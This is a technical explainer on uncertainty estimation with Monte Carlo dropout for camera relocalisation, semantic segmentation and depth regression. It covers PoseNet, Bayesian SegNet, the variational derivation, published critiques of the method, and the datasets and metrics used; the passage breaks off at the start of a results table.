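# Bayesian deep learning for camera relocalisation, semantic segmentation and depth regression in safety-critical perception

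## Three perception tasks and two kinds of uncertainty

Bayesian deep learning methods estimate the uncertainty of a deep neural network's predictions. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output through layers of arithmetic that use millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training finds one value for each weight, while the Bayesian approach keeps a distribution of plausible values and measures uncertainty by the spread in the resulting predictions. Between 2015 and 2017, Alex Kendall, Roberto Cipolla, Yarin Gal and colleagues at the University of Cambridge applied this approach to three problems in computer vision: finding where a camera is, labelling every pixel of a scene, and estimating distances from a single image.

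Driverless cars and mobile robots act on the results of camera relocalisation, semantic segmentation and depth regression, so a wrong result that looks right is dangerous. Kendall and Gal (2017) open *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that a high uncertainty on that prediction might have led to a better decision.

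### The tasks, and how each can fail

Camera relocalisation means finding a camera's position and orientation in a known place from a single image. This pose has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation. In *PoseNet*, Kendall, Grimes and Cipolla (2015) trained a network to predict the pose directly from a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. The network outputs seven numbers because it represents orientation as a quaternion, four numbers that describe a rotation once scaled to unit length. It runs without a map, using about 50 megabytes of weights instead, but must be retrained for each new site.

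In *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019) explain how pose regression networks can fail. The last layer adds a weighted sum of learned displacements to a fixed point, with weights that depend on the image. If all the training photographs were taken along one line, displacements along that line are enough to fit them, and no sum of those displacements leaves the line. To test this, they trained networks on film shot while riding up an escalator and tested them on images from the other lane. PoseNet and a later network, MapNet, both placed the test images on the training line. Active Search, an older method that matches points in the image to a 3D model and computes the pose geometrically, handled the case well. A car whose training drive kept to one lane has the same problem, since the network could place an image from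 the next lane in the wrong one.

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class label such as road or pedestrian. *Bayesian SegNet* (Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla, 2015) uses road images of 360 by 480 pixels, which gives 172,800 labels per image. Its example of an important error is confusing a pedestrian with a street sign or a cyclist. A vehicle that mistook a pedestrian for a sign would plan for an object that stays still, although the pedestrian may step off the kerb.

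Monocular depth regression predicts the distance to the surface at every pixel from a single image ("regression" means predicting a quantity rather than a category). Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) point out in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* that infinitely many scenes could produce the same image, and that even among plausible scenes the overall scale is ambiguous, since a doll's house can look like a room in a photograph. When they gave their network's predictions the correct average log depth for each image, the error in log depth fell from 0.28 to 0.22, so about a fifth of the error came from scale alone.

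A depth network therefore depends on regularities in its training images. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) examines which ones a network called MonoDepth learned from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. The experimenters pasted cars into road images and varied their size and vertical position separately. The estimated distance followed the position, and changing the size alone had no effect. This matches the formula Z = fY/y, where f is the focal length, Y the height of the camera above a flat road, and y how far below the horizon the object touches the ground. The formula holds for any object on the road, but the network first has to detect the object. When the experimenters pasted in a fridge and a dog, neither of which occurs in the training data, the depth map showed flat road where they stood. Adding a dark shadow underneath, like the shadows under the cars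 in KITTI, made both appear, though the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors. The tests cover one network and one dataset, but a vehicle that acts on a plausible depth map with an obstacle missing could hit that obstacle.

### Datasets and accuracy measures

The experiments repeatedly use six image datasets. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced Cityscapes, the larger of the two road datasets.

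| Dataset | Contents | Task | Description in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Landmarks | Five outdoor sites, phone video by a pedestrian | Relocalisation | Kendall and colleagues |
| 7 Scenes | Seven indoor scenes a few metres across, from a colour-and-depth camera | Relocalisation | Kendall and colleagues |
| CamVid | Cambridge road video, day and dusk; 367 training and 233 test images, 11 classes | Segmentation | Kendall and Gal |
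| Cityscapes | Streets in 50 cities, mostly German; 5,000 images with fine labels, 20,000 with coarse ones, 19 scored classes | Segmentation | Cordts and colleagues |
| NYUv2 | 464 indoor scenes from a Microsoft Kinect; 1,449 images with 40 classes | Segmentation, depth | Kendall and Gal |
| Make3D | 400 training and 134 test images with laser-scanner depth | Depth | Kendall and Gal |

Relocalisation is usually scored by median pose error, in metres and degrees. PoseNet's medians at King's College, one of the Cambridge sites, are 1.92 m and 5.40°. Each error exceeds its median on half the test images, and the median doesn't show by how much.

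The main metric for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it is the number of pixels correctly given that label divided by the number that have it in the prediction or the truth. This gives IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and the main reported figure is the mean over classes. The counts are pooled over the whole test set, so large objects dominate them, as Cordts and colleagues warn. For example, if the only pedestrians in a test set are a nearby one of 5,000 pixels and a distant one of 50, a network that labels the first perfectly and misses the second has a pedestrian IoU of 0.99.

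Two error measures are common in depth regression. With d for the predicted depth, t for the true depth and n pixels, the relative error is rel = (1/n) Σ |d − t| / t, and the root-mean-square error is rms = √((1/n) Σ (d − t)²). A 2 m error counts the same in rms at any distance, but in rel it counts ten times as much on an object 4 m away as on one 40 m away.

### Why an ordinary network gives no warning

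All these scores are averages over a test set, but a vehicle needs a measure of how reliable the prediction is for the image its camera has just taken. An ordinary network's output does not include one. A regression network returns only its prediction, so PoseNet returns a pose in the same form for a photograph of the wrong city as for one of King's College. Kendall and Cipolla (2015), in *Modelling Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Camera Relocalization*, object that such an output gives no way to tell a sensible prediction from a random guess.

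Classification networks end in a softmax, which exponentiates the raw score for each class and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. People often read these results as the model's confidence, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) call a mistake in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. The results depend only on the differences between scores. With just two classes, raw scores of 2 for road and 0 for footpath give road 88%, and so do scores of 12 and 10. The softmax also has no share for "none of these", so a pixel on a boat lying across the carriageway still has its whole 100% divided among the eleven CamVid classes.

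Far from the training data, softmax scores can be misleadingly high. Most vision networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, so each raw score is a function made of linear pieces joined together. Far enough out in any direction, the input stays within a single piece, where the gap between the top two raw scores generally keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that such networks almost always give high confidence there. Pixel values are bounded, so no photograph lies arbitrarily far out, and the result doesn't establish what happens on a particular street at night. It does show that softmax scores can't be relied on to drop as the input gets stranger.

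### Ranking and calibration

A system's uncertainty estimates can rank its predictions well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Ranking quality is how well the estimates sort predictions from most to least likely to be wrong, whatever their scale. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed frequency, so in a well-calibrated system, 80% of the predictions given 80% confidence are right.

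A depth network can rank its errors perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the typical errors for four objects are 1, 2, 4 and 8 m, but the network predicts 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The predicted errors put the objects in the right order, so a system that passes the worst quarter of its predictions to a radar will pick the right object. But if errors follow a bell curve, a margin of two predicted errors should cover the true depth about 95% of the time. Here it covers it about 68% of the time, because the predicted errors are half the typical ones.

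If a network ranks its errors correctly but states each one at half its true size, doubling the stated errors fixes it. Rescaling can't fix a network that is calibrated but can't rank its errors. For example, a classifier that is right on 80% of pixels and assigns 80% confidence to every pixel is perfectly calibrated over the test set, but its confidence doesn't help find the wrong pixels. Kendall and Gal therefore checked the two properties separately. They tested ranking with curves made by removing the most uncertain pixels step by step, and calibration with plots of predicted probability against observed frequency. Later work often condenses calibration into one number, the expected calibration error.

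### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The right response to high uncertainty depends on its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, so more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and it can be reduced with more training data.

The edge between road and pavement is a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses it too. The people who label training images draw that edge in slightly different places, so the network trains on conflicting answers. Labelling ten times as many kerbs would not settle which side a blurred pixel belongs to. When Cordts and colleagues had different annotators label the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after excluding pixels that either had marked as unclear.

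A snow-covered road would produce epistemic uncertainty in a network trained on Cityscapes, which was deliberately recorded without heavy rain or snow. Many settings of the network's weights will fit the training images about equally well but give different predictions for the snow, and training on winter recordings would reduce those differences. Kendall and Gal show a milder case from CamVid, in which their network failed to segment a footpath. Epistemic uncertainty was high on the footpath, but aleatoric uncertainty was not.

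These definitions depend heavily on the phrase "more data of the same kind". *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring something extra can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and a sensor that detects the height step at the kerb would do that for the blurred pixels. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty fits neither definition. In its construction, a hidden two-way switch completely determines the answer, but data of the kind met in deployment carry no information about the switch. The uncertainty stays at one bit however much of that data arrives, although nothing about it is random, and one observation of a different kind removes it. Scale is a rough parallel in perception. Images from a single camera can leave the overall size of an unfamiliar scene undetermined however many there are, while one laser reading settles it. A claim that an uncertainty is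 reducible should therefore specify which data would reduce it.

### Bayesian neural networks

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are right, so measuring it takes more than one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a broad probability distribution over the weights that represents beliefs about them before seeing data. Training raises the probability of weight settings that fit the data and lowers the probability of those that don't, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. To make a prediction, one would run the network with every setting of the weights and average the outputs, counting each in proportion to the posterior probability of the weights that produced it.

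Suppose a pixel is either road or footpath, and only two weight settings remain, equally probable. If both output 50% road, the average is 50%. The average is also 50% if one outputs 100% road and the other 100% footpath, but then the uncertainty arises because the two settings give different predictions. The usual formula separates these cases with entropy, a measure of spread that is one bit for an even split between two classes and zero for certainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives the epistemic uncertainty, which is 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the first case and 1 − 0 = 1 bit in the second. For depth or pose, epistemic uncertainty is measured by the variance of the predictions across weight settings.

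Researchers disagree about what such numbers measure. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the entropy difference is only an estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and sometimes a very poor one. It also criticises the field, including Kendall and Gal, for using one word for several distinct quantities. *Position* (2025), written about language-model agents, identifies a conflict between definitions that also appears in the pixel example. The two contradictory settings give maximal epistemic uncertainty if it is measured by disagreement, but rather little if it is measured by the number of models still plausible, since only two are left. Two papers' figures for "epistemic uncertainty" are comparable only if they use the same formula.

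The larger practical obstacle is computing the posterior. By Bayes' rule, p(W | data) = p(data | W) p(W) / p(data), where W stands for all the network's weights. The two terms in the numerator are easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, but the denominator is a sum over every possible setting. SegNet, a comparatively small segmentation network, has 29.45 million weights, and if each could take only two values, the number of settings would have almost nine million digits. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so every working system approximates it. The Cambridge group used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random units switched off and estimates uncertainty from the spread of the outputs.

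## How to get uncertainty from dropout, and whether the result is Bayesian

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, which is when a network fits quirks of its training examples and so predicts less well on new ones. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen units, so the output can't depend on one particular combination of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so the output varies between passes (runs of the network) on the same input.

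### The procedure

1. Choose which layers get dropout, and a rate r, the probability of switching off a unit. (Papers write p for this rate or for the probability of keeping a unit, so check before copying a setting.)
2. Train the network. For every training example, draw a random mask of zeros and ones for those layers and multiply the units by it. Divide the surviving units by 1 − r, so that the average signal stays the same. Use the same mask when computing the weight updates.
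3. At test time, keep drawing masks. Run T passes on the same input, with new masks each time.
4. Average the T outputs to get the prediction. For a classifier, average the softmax probabilities.
5. Compute a measure of spread over the T outputs and use it as the uncertainty.

Averaging raw scores instead of probabilities in step 4 can hide disagreement between passes. Suppose the score for road is 10 higher than the score for footpath in one pass and 4 lower in another. The average gap is 3, which the softmax turns into a 95% probability of road. The separate passes give road probabilities of 99.995% and 1.8%, which average 51%. In step 3, dropout should stay in training mode but batch normalisation should stay in test mode, because in training mode it rescales a layer's values using statistics of the current batch.

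Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, using networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units. At a point far beyond the data, ordinary dropout and Monte Carlo dropout both gave senseless values, but only Monte Carlo dropout produced a wide uncertainty band to indicate that the value was unreliable. On the same data, the band kept widening with distance when the network used ReLU units but stayed bounded when it used tanh units, which level off for large inputs. The design of the network therefore partly determines how uncertainty grows away from the data.

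They also rotated an image of a handwritten 1 in twelve steps and ran 100 passes on each. The network labelled two of the intermediate images as 5s, but the softmax value for that class varied widely between passes. A single pass could have given a 5 with high confidence.

### Why the procedure counts as variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior p with a simpler distribution q, the closest member of a family that is easy to sample from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(W) log[q(W) / p(W)], measures how far q is from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when q puts probability where p has very little.

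This seems to require the posterior itself, but Bayes' rule gives a way round. Replacing the posterior by p(data | W) p(W) / p(data) gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = −E[log p(data | W)] + KL(q ‖ prior) + log p(data),

where E is the average over weights drawn from q. The impossible sum over all weight settings appears only in the last term, which does not depend on q. Minimising the other two terms is therefore enough. One is small when the sampled networks fit the data, and the other is small when q stays near the prior.

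Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that reproduces dropout. In each layer, W = M · diag(z), where M is a matrix of learned weights and z holds a random zero or one for each unit that feeds the layer. A zero removes every weight leading from that unit, which has the same effect as dropping the unit. Each pass with dropout therefore uses one sample from q. If two units feed an output through weights of 3 and 5, and r is 0.5, then q gives a probability of one quarter to each of (3, 5), (3, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 0). Training can change the weights 3 and 5 but not these probabilities.

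With this q, the fit term becomes the ordinary training loss, summed over the N training examples. A single random mask per example gives an unbiased estimate of this sum. For a classifier, −log p(label | image, W) is the usual cross-entropy loss. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1/τ, it is the squared error times τ/2, plus a constant.

The KL term becomes weight decay, the standard penalty on the squared size of the weights. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with variance 1/l², the divergence is approximately (1 − r) l² ‖M‖² / 2, plus terms that do not involve M. Dividing everything by τN leaves

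(1/N) Σ loss + λ ‖M‖², with λ = (1 − r) l² / (2τN).

Anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has minimised this expression. The network needs no retraining and no extra parameters before it can supply an uncertainty. (The paper presents the target as a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions, but the same algebra applies to a Bayesian neural network.)

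The weight decay λ, dropout rate r, prior length-scale l and dataset size N together fix the noise precision, τ = (1 − r) l² / (2Nλ). For regression, the full predictive variance is the variance over the passes plus 1/τ. Because 1/τ is the same for every input, this basic version can't represent some pixels being noisier than others.

### Choosing the layers, the rate and the number of passes

The derivation puts dropout before every weight layer, but few vision networks do that. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) describes the usual practice of applying it only to the final dense layers, which hold most of the parameters. Weights without dropout have a single value under q, so the spread of predictions does not reflect any uncertainty about them. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) shows that applying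 dropout to the input as well can prevent even a deep network from having low variance at two inputs with very different predictions.

A higher dropout rate generally gives more spread in the predictions, and so a larger uncertainty estimate. When Gal and colleagues wrote, most vision networks used 0.5, because trying several rates means training a large network several times. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, recommends higher rates for larger networks, within limits. For example, a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units fitted its data poorly at 0.75 and did not converge at 0.9. Grid search is still used to choose the rate. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports the highest accuracy at rates between 8% and 18% and settles on 12.5%, but the most accurate rate does not necessarily give the best uncertainty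 estimates.

More passes give a steadier estimate. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. The mean stabilises in fewer passes than the variance. If the outputs are normally distributed, the standard error of the variance is about 47% of its value with 10 passes and about 20% with 50. With 10 passes, a threshold on the variance will therefore flag some pixels and miss others by chance. The passes are independent and can run in parallel, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that limited hardware may not have the capacity for this, in which case every pass adds to the delay.

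### Variance, entropy, mutual information and variation ratio

For depth or pose, the natural statistic is the variance of the T outputs. For classification there are several statistics, and they can rank the same pixels differently. Suppose there are two classes, and three passes give one pixel pedestrian probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and another pixel 0.5 every time. Both pixels average 0.5, so the entropy of the average is the same for both, but only the first has any variance across passes.

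| Statistic | Passes 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | Passes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of single passes | 0.65 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 0.35 bits | 0 bits |
| Variance of the probability | 0.107 | 0 |
| Variation ratio | 1/3 | 0 |

Suppose three dropout passes on a two-class problem give one pixel probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the same class, and give another pixel 0.5 each time. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, so it is 1 bit for both pixels and can't tell them apart. Mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual passes. The first pixel's passes have entropies of 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65, so its mutual information is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. The second pixel's passes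 each have an entropy of 1 bit, so its mutual information is 0.

The variation ratio is the share of passes whose top class differs from the most common top class. The table counts a tie at 0.5 as pedestrian. Near a tie, small differences between passes can change the ratio considerably. For example, passes of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51 would also give 1/3. If each pass instead draws a label at random according to its probabilities, the ratio tends towards one minus the averaged probability of the top class, which is 0.5 for both pixels. A reported variation ratio therefore means little without its definition.

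A threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another with a different number of classes, because the maximum entropy depends on that number. It is 3.46 bits for CamVid's 11 classes and 4.25 bits for the 19 of Cityscapes. Using few passes also biases mutual information downwards, because the average of a few samples tends to have lower entropy than the average of many.

### The spread need not shrink as data grow

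Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the amount of training data grows. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout distribution does not narrow with more data if the dropout rate is fixed, which can be shown even in a network with one weight.

In a network with one weight, the output is the weight times the input. If the true slope is 2 and dropout removes the weight half the time, half the passes use the learned value m and half use 0. The value of m does not affect the error of the passes that use 0, so the loss is lowest at m = 2, where the other passes fit the data. At input 1 the network then outputs 2 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is 1, half the right answer, and the variance is 1. Adding a thousand examples multiplies every term of the loss by the same factor, so the minimum stays at m = 2 and the variance stays at 1.

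A wide network is less wrong but has the same defect. If 100 units each carry a copy of the input, training divides the slope among them, and the average becomes 1.98 with a variance of 0.039. These figures don't depend on the number of examples either, and the spread in this example measures how many units share the slope.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. Training minimises an average loss plus a penalty. Copying the whole dataset any number of times doesn't change the average, so it doesn't change the trained weights or the dropout distribution either. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and it does assume a fixed penalty, whereas the λ in the derivation falls as N grows. In the one-weight network, though, a falling λ makes the problem worse, because the variance then rises towards 1 as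 examples are added. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) also concludes from its own derivation that the dropout probability effectively fixes the uncertainty in advance.

### Faults in the approximation

The derivation also has a mathematical gap. A Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any finite set of values, but the dropout distribution puts all its probability on such a set, so the KL divergence between the two is undefined. The original derivation replaced each point with a very narrow Gaussian, while Gal's thesis restricted the prior to a grid of numbers that a computer can represent. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018), which shares Ghahramani as an author with the original derivation, proves that both repairs lead to the same limit once a constant that grows without bound is subtracted. The limiting objective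 has the same gradients as dropout training, so the training algorithm does not change.

The drawback is that the limit, which Hron and colleagues call quasi-KL, is no longer a proper measure of distance between distributions. It favours placing the points where the posterior is dense, but its minimum is not zero, and they leave open whether minimising it gives a sensible approximation. They suggest that this is why people have to tune the prior on validation data and can't choose it using the objective.

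Gaussian dropout multiplies units by Gaussian noise. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) interprets it as Bayesian inference with a prior proportional to 1/|w|. That prior has infinite mass around zero, and in standard networks the data do not remove it. The posterior therefore can't be normalised, which leaves no valid posterior for the variational distribution q to approximate.

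A different objection concerns the gaps between groups of training data. Foong and colleagues consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and dropout on the hidden units. The variance of its output at input x is

Σ Var[wᵢ] · ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + Var[b],

where wᵢ is the random weight leaving unit i, aᵢ(x) is a linear function of the input and b is the final offset. The square of a ReLU applied to a linear function curves upwards everywhere or is flat, and so does a sum of such terms. Along a straight line between two points, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If the uncertainty is low at both, it is low all the way between them, and no choice of weights, prior or training method can change that.

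They compared dropout with two much more accurate methods on a small problem with two clusters of data. One was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but reliable way of sampling the posterior, and the other was the Gaussian process that the network approaches when it is very wide. Both gave markedly higher uncertainty in the gap between the clusters, but dropout was as certain there as at the data. A camera network trained at noon and at night would fail in the same way if its uncertainty stayed low at dusk.

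The result for one hidden layer does not carry over directly to deep vision networks. Foong and colleagues prove that a dropout network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and variance arbitrarily closely. Training does not necessarily find such a match, however, and deeper networks in their experiments were still similarly overconfident. Those experiments used small, low-dimensional datasets, where a new point often lies between old ones. This happens less often with photographs because they have so many dimensions, so the size of the effect in segmentation or depth estimation is uncertain.

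Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, 2021) argue that MC dropout is not Bayesian. They fitted a one-layer regression with ten weights, for which the exact posterior is known. Dropout could represent only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the model, none of which was the true one, so it gave the true model zero probability. Its divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for several Gaussian approximations. This test is harsh because any finite collection of networks, including an ensemble of separately trained ones, would almost certainly fail it, even if the networks closely surrounded the true model.

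Their argument about where the 1,024 versions lie is stronger. Each version is the same vector of learned weights with some entries set to zero, so dropout produces many separate peaks even when the true posterior has one. The probability of each mask is also fixed before training. In the one-weight network, w = 0 still has probability one half after a thousand examples have shown that the slope is 2, whereas a posterior would give it a probability of almost zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore describe dropout as changing the model by adding on-off switches to the weights, then sampling those switches from their prior without updating them on the data.

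The term "variational inference" fairly describes how dropout training arrives at its weights, but it is much less justified as a claim that the spread of dropout samples approximates the posterior's spread. The name alone is not a reason to expect the uncertainty to fall with more data or rise in gaps in the training data.

### Learning the rate

The most direct reply to Osband is to learn the dropout rate r from the data. The KL term then gains −K·H(r) for a layer with K units, where H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r) is the entropy of the on-off switch. Gal and colleagues add this term to the loss. Because H is largest at r = 0.5, it pushes the rate towards 0.5, and more strongly in wide layers. The KL term is divided by the number of training examples N, while the average loss is not, so as N grows the fit to the data dominates and the rate falls.

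Training by gradients needs an output that changes smoothly with r, and a unit that is either on or off does not provide one. Concrete dropout replaces the switch with

z = sigmoid( [log r − log(1 − r) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t ),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and t is a small constant such as 0.1. The network multiplies the unit by 1 − z. With r = 0.2, a draw of u = 0.5 gives z of about 0.000001 and the unit stays on, while u = 0.9 gives 0.9997 and the unit is practically off. Only draws close to 0.8 give something in between. The formula is smooth in r, so training can adjust the rate of each layer together with the weights.

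In the paper's simplest experiment, the network learned a straight line from data with noise of standard deviation 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, the epistemic uncertainty shrank, and the estimated noise approached its true value. On CamVid, the segmentation network DenseNet reached a mean IoU of 65.8% without dropout. With repeated passes, it reached 67.2% using a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 and 67.4% using learned rates. The learned rates also improved calibration. The gain in accuracy over hand-tuning is tiny, so the practical benefit is mainly that one training run replaces a search that could take weeks. The learned rates were high in the second and last layers and near zero in the first and middle ones, unlike the placement found by hand for Bayesian SegNet.

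Learning the dropout rate does not make the dropout distribution match the posterior. The one-weight network shows why. Here, each example has input 1 and output 2, the noise has variance 1, and the prior on the weight is a standard Gaussian. The table gives the variance of the network's output at input 1, with weight decay set as the derivation prescribes.

| Examples | Exact posterior | Dropout, rate fixed at 0.5 | Dropout, learned rate |
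|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.83 | 0.00000004 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | practically 0 |

With a fixed rate, the variance grows when it should shrink. With a learned rate, it shrinks far too fast, because this family can represent uncertainty only about whether the weight is m or zero, and ten examples nearly rule out zero. It cannot represent uncertainty about whether the slope is 1.8 or 2.1. Wide networks lose their spread more slowly, since the entropy term grows with the number of units, but the example supports the warning by Osband and colleagues that concrete dropout has no guarantee on its error relative to exact inference.

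Tuning the dropout rate through the variational objective has also had mixed results. In *Deep Insights*, the objective rose and fell with the quality of test predictions for some assumed noise levels. For another noise level, the objective was better for a rate of 0.5 than for no dropout, although 0.5 gave worse test results.

Approximating a distribution over functions avoids dropout's on-off weights. Carvalho, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference*, do this for segmentation and depth with a Gaussian process whose prior comes from a very wide Bayesian network. Training pulls the uncertainty towards that prior at inputs far from the data, and one pass then gives both kinds of uncertainty. They report good calibration, and errors comparable to those of methods that work on the weights. However, their mini-batch objective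 is not a bound for the whole dataset, so this method also departs from standard variational inference.

### Judging the method by its results

Many users of dropout don't mind whether it is Bayesian, as long as its uncertainty estimates are useful. Critics such as Foong and colleagues accept that an unreasonable prior and a poor approximation might together give useful estimates that have little to do with the exact Bayesian answer.

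The spread of predictions across dropout masks can also be informative for a reason that does not depend on a posterior. With a squared-error loss, the average loss at a training input equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance over the masks. Training therefore reduces the variance at inputs similar to the training inputs, but nothing in the loss reduces it elsewhere. This is consistent with the wide band that appeared beyond the carbon dioxide data.

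The early evidence on prediction quality was good. Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten small regression datasets, using root-mean-square error and log-likelihood, a score that rewards accurate predictions with realistic error bars. Dropout matched or beat both methods on all but one dataset, where an alternative had a lower error. Some margins were small. On Boston house prices, dropout's error was 2.97 and the better alternative's was 3.01, each with a standard error of almost 0.2. On the same data, setting the dropout rate to zero raised the error only to 3.07 and lowered the log-likelihood from −2.46 to −2.59. Gal and colleagues later ranked four methods on similar datasets, with 1 as the best rank. Dropout averaged 2.56 with hand-tuned rates and 2.44 with learned rates, while a deep Gaussian process averaged 1.44.

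Such comparisons use test data that resemble the training data. A team building a perception system can likewise measure ranking quality and calibration on held-out images, whether or not dropout is Bayesian. Whether it is Bayesian matters for scenes that no test set contains, where the team would have to rely on theoretical properties instead of measurements, and dropout lacks the properties that would help most.

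Exact inference alone would not settle those cases either, because far from the data the answer depends on the prior. Foong and colleagues give an example of how hard it is to choose one. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, an apparently harmless standard Gaussian prior on every weight implies outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000, for data scaled to a standard deviation of about 1.

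## Camera relocalisation: Bayesian PoseNet and what followed

Kendall and Cipolla applied Monte Carlo dropout to PoseNet to make Bayesian PoseNet, which runs many forward passes in almost the same time as one. Averaging their outputs made position estimates more accurate outdoors. The model's uncertainty rises with its error at King's College, but a 2025 retest found little relationship between uncertainty and error in most other scenes.

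### How PoseNet learns a pose

Kendall and colleagues built PoseNet from GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They replaced its softmax classifiers with layers that output a position x and a quaternion q, and added a layer of 2,048 units before the final output. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + β ‖q/‖q‖ − q̂‖,

where x̂ and q̂ are the true position and orientation. The first term is in metres, the second is a distance between two quaternions, and β sets the exchange rate between them. An orientation error of 1° is a quaternion distance of about 0.009, so with β = 250 it costs as much as a position error of about 2.2 m. The best β differed between scenes, from 120 to 750 indoors and from 250 to 2,000 outdoors, and finding it took a grid search.

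The true poses came from structure from motion, which reconstructs a scene and the camera positions from overlapping photographs, so people only had to film each site. The datasets are small (Shop Façade has 231 training images), so the group started from weights already trained to classify millions of other images. Training then took about an hour, and one pass through the network takes 5 ms.

The group also tried photographs with dusk, night, fog, rain and motion blur, none of which occurred in training. Structure from motion failed on all of these images, so the group had no true poses for comparison and judged the predictions by overlaying the predicted view on the photograph. The error in the blur examples is systematic, because blur enlarges a building's outline and the predicted camera position moves closer to the building. A driver relying on such a system would want it to report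 high uncertainty on these images.

### Dropout in the last layers only

When Kendall and Cipolla put dropout after every layer, as the derivation requires, localisation became about 10% less accurate. They got the best results with dropout only next to the final layers, which had started from random weights. Their explanation is that the earlier layers had learned without dropout to rely on particular combinations of units, which dropout then breaks. They kept the standard dropout rate of 0.5 and did not try others.

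This choice makes the method fast, because the 21 convolutional layers give the same output on every pass and only the last two layers need repeating. It also narrows what the uncertainty covers. If the convolutional layers turn a strange photograph into features like those of a familiar one, the spread across passes will be small.

Kendall and Cipolla fitted a single Gaussian to the sampled poses and used its mean as the prediction. They used the trace of its covariance matrix as the uncertainty, separately for position and orientation. For position, the trace is the sum of the variances along the three axes. They also tried the determinant, which is the product of the variances along the Gaussian's principal axes and measures its volume, but it worked less well because the Gaussians were often long and thin. Suppose the position samples for one image have standard deviations of 2 m, 0.1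 m and 0.1 m, and those for another have 0.32 m in every direction. The traces are 4.02 and 0.31, which correctly ranks the first image as more uncertain. The determinants are 0.0004 and 0.001, which reverses the ranking.

The geometric median, a mixture of Gaussians and the mean of the largest cluster all allow for samples that form several clusters, but they gave poorer uncertainty estimates than the single Gaussian. The variance across 128 different crops of the image also correlated with the error, but less strongly than the variance across dropout passes.

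### Accuracy and running time

The table gives median errors from Kendall and Cipolla, with 100 passes for Bayesian PoseNet. The first column uses the pose of the most similar training image, as measured on PoseNet's 2,048 features.

| Scene | Nearest training image | PoseNet | PoseNet, 128 crops | Bayesian PoseNet |
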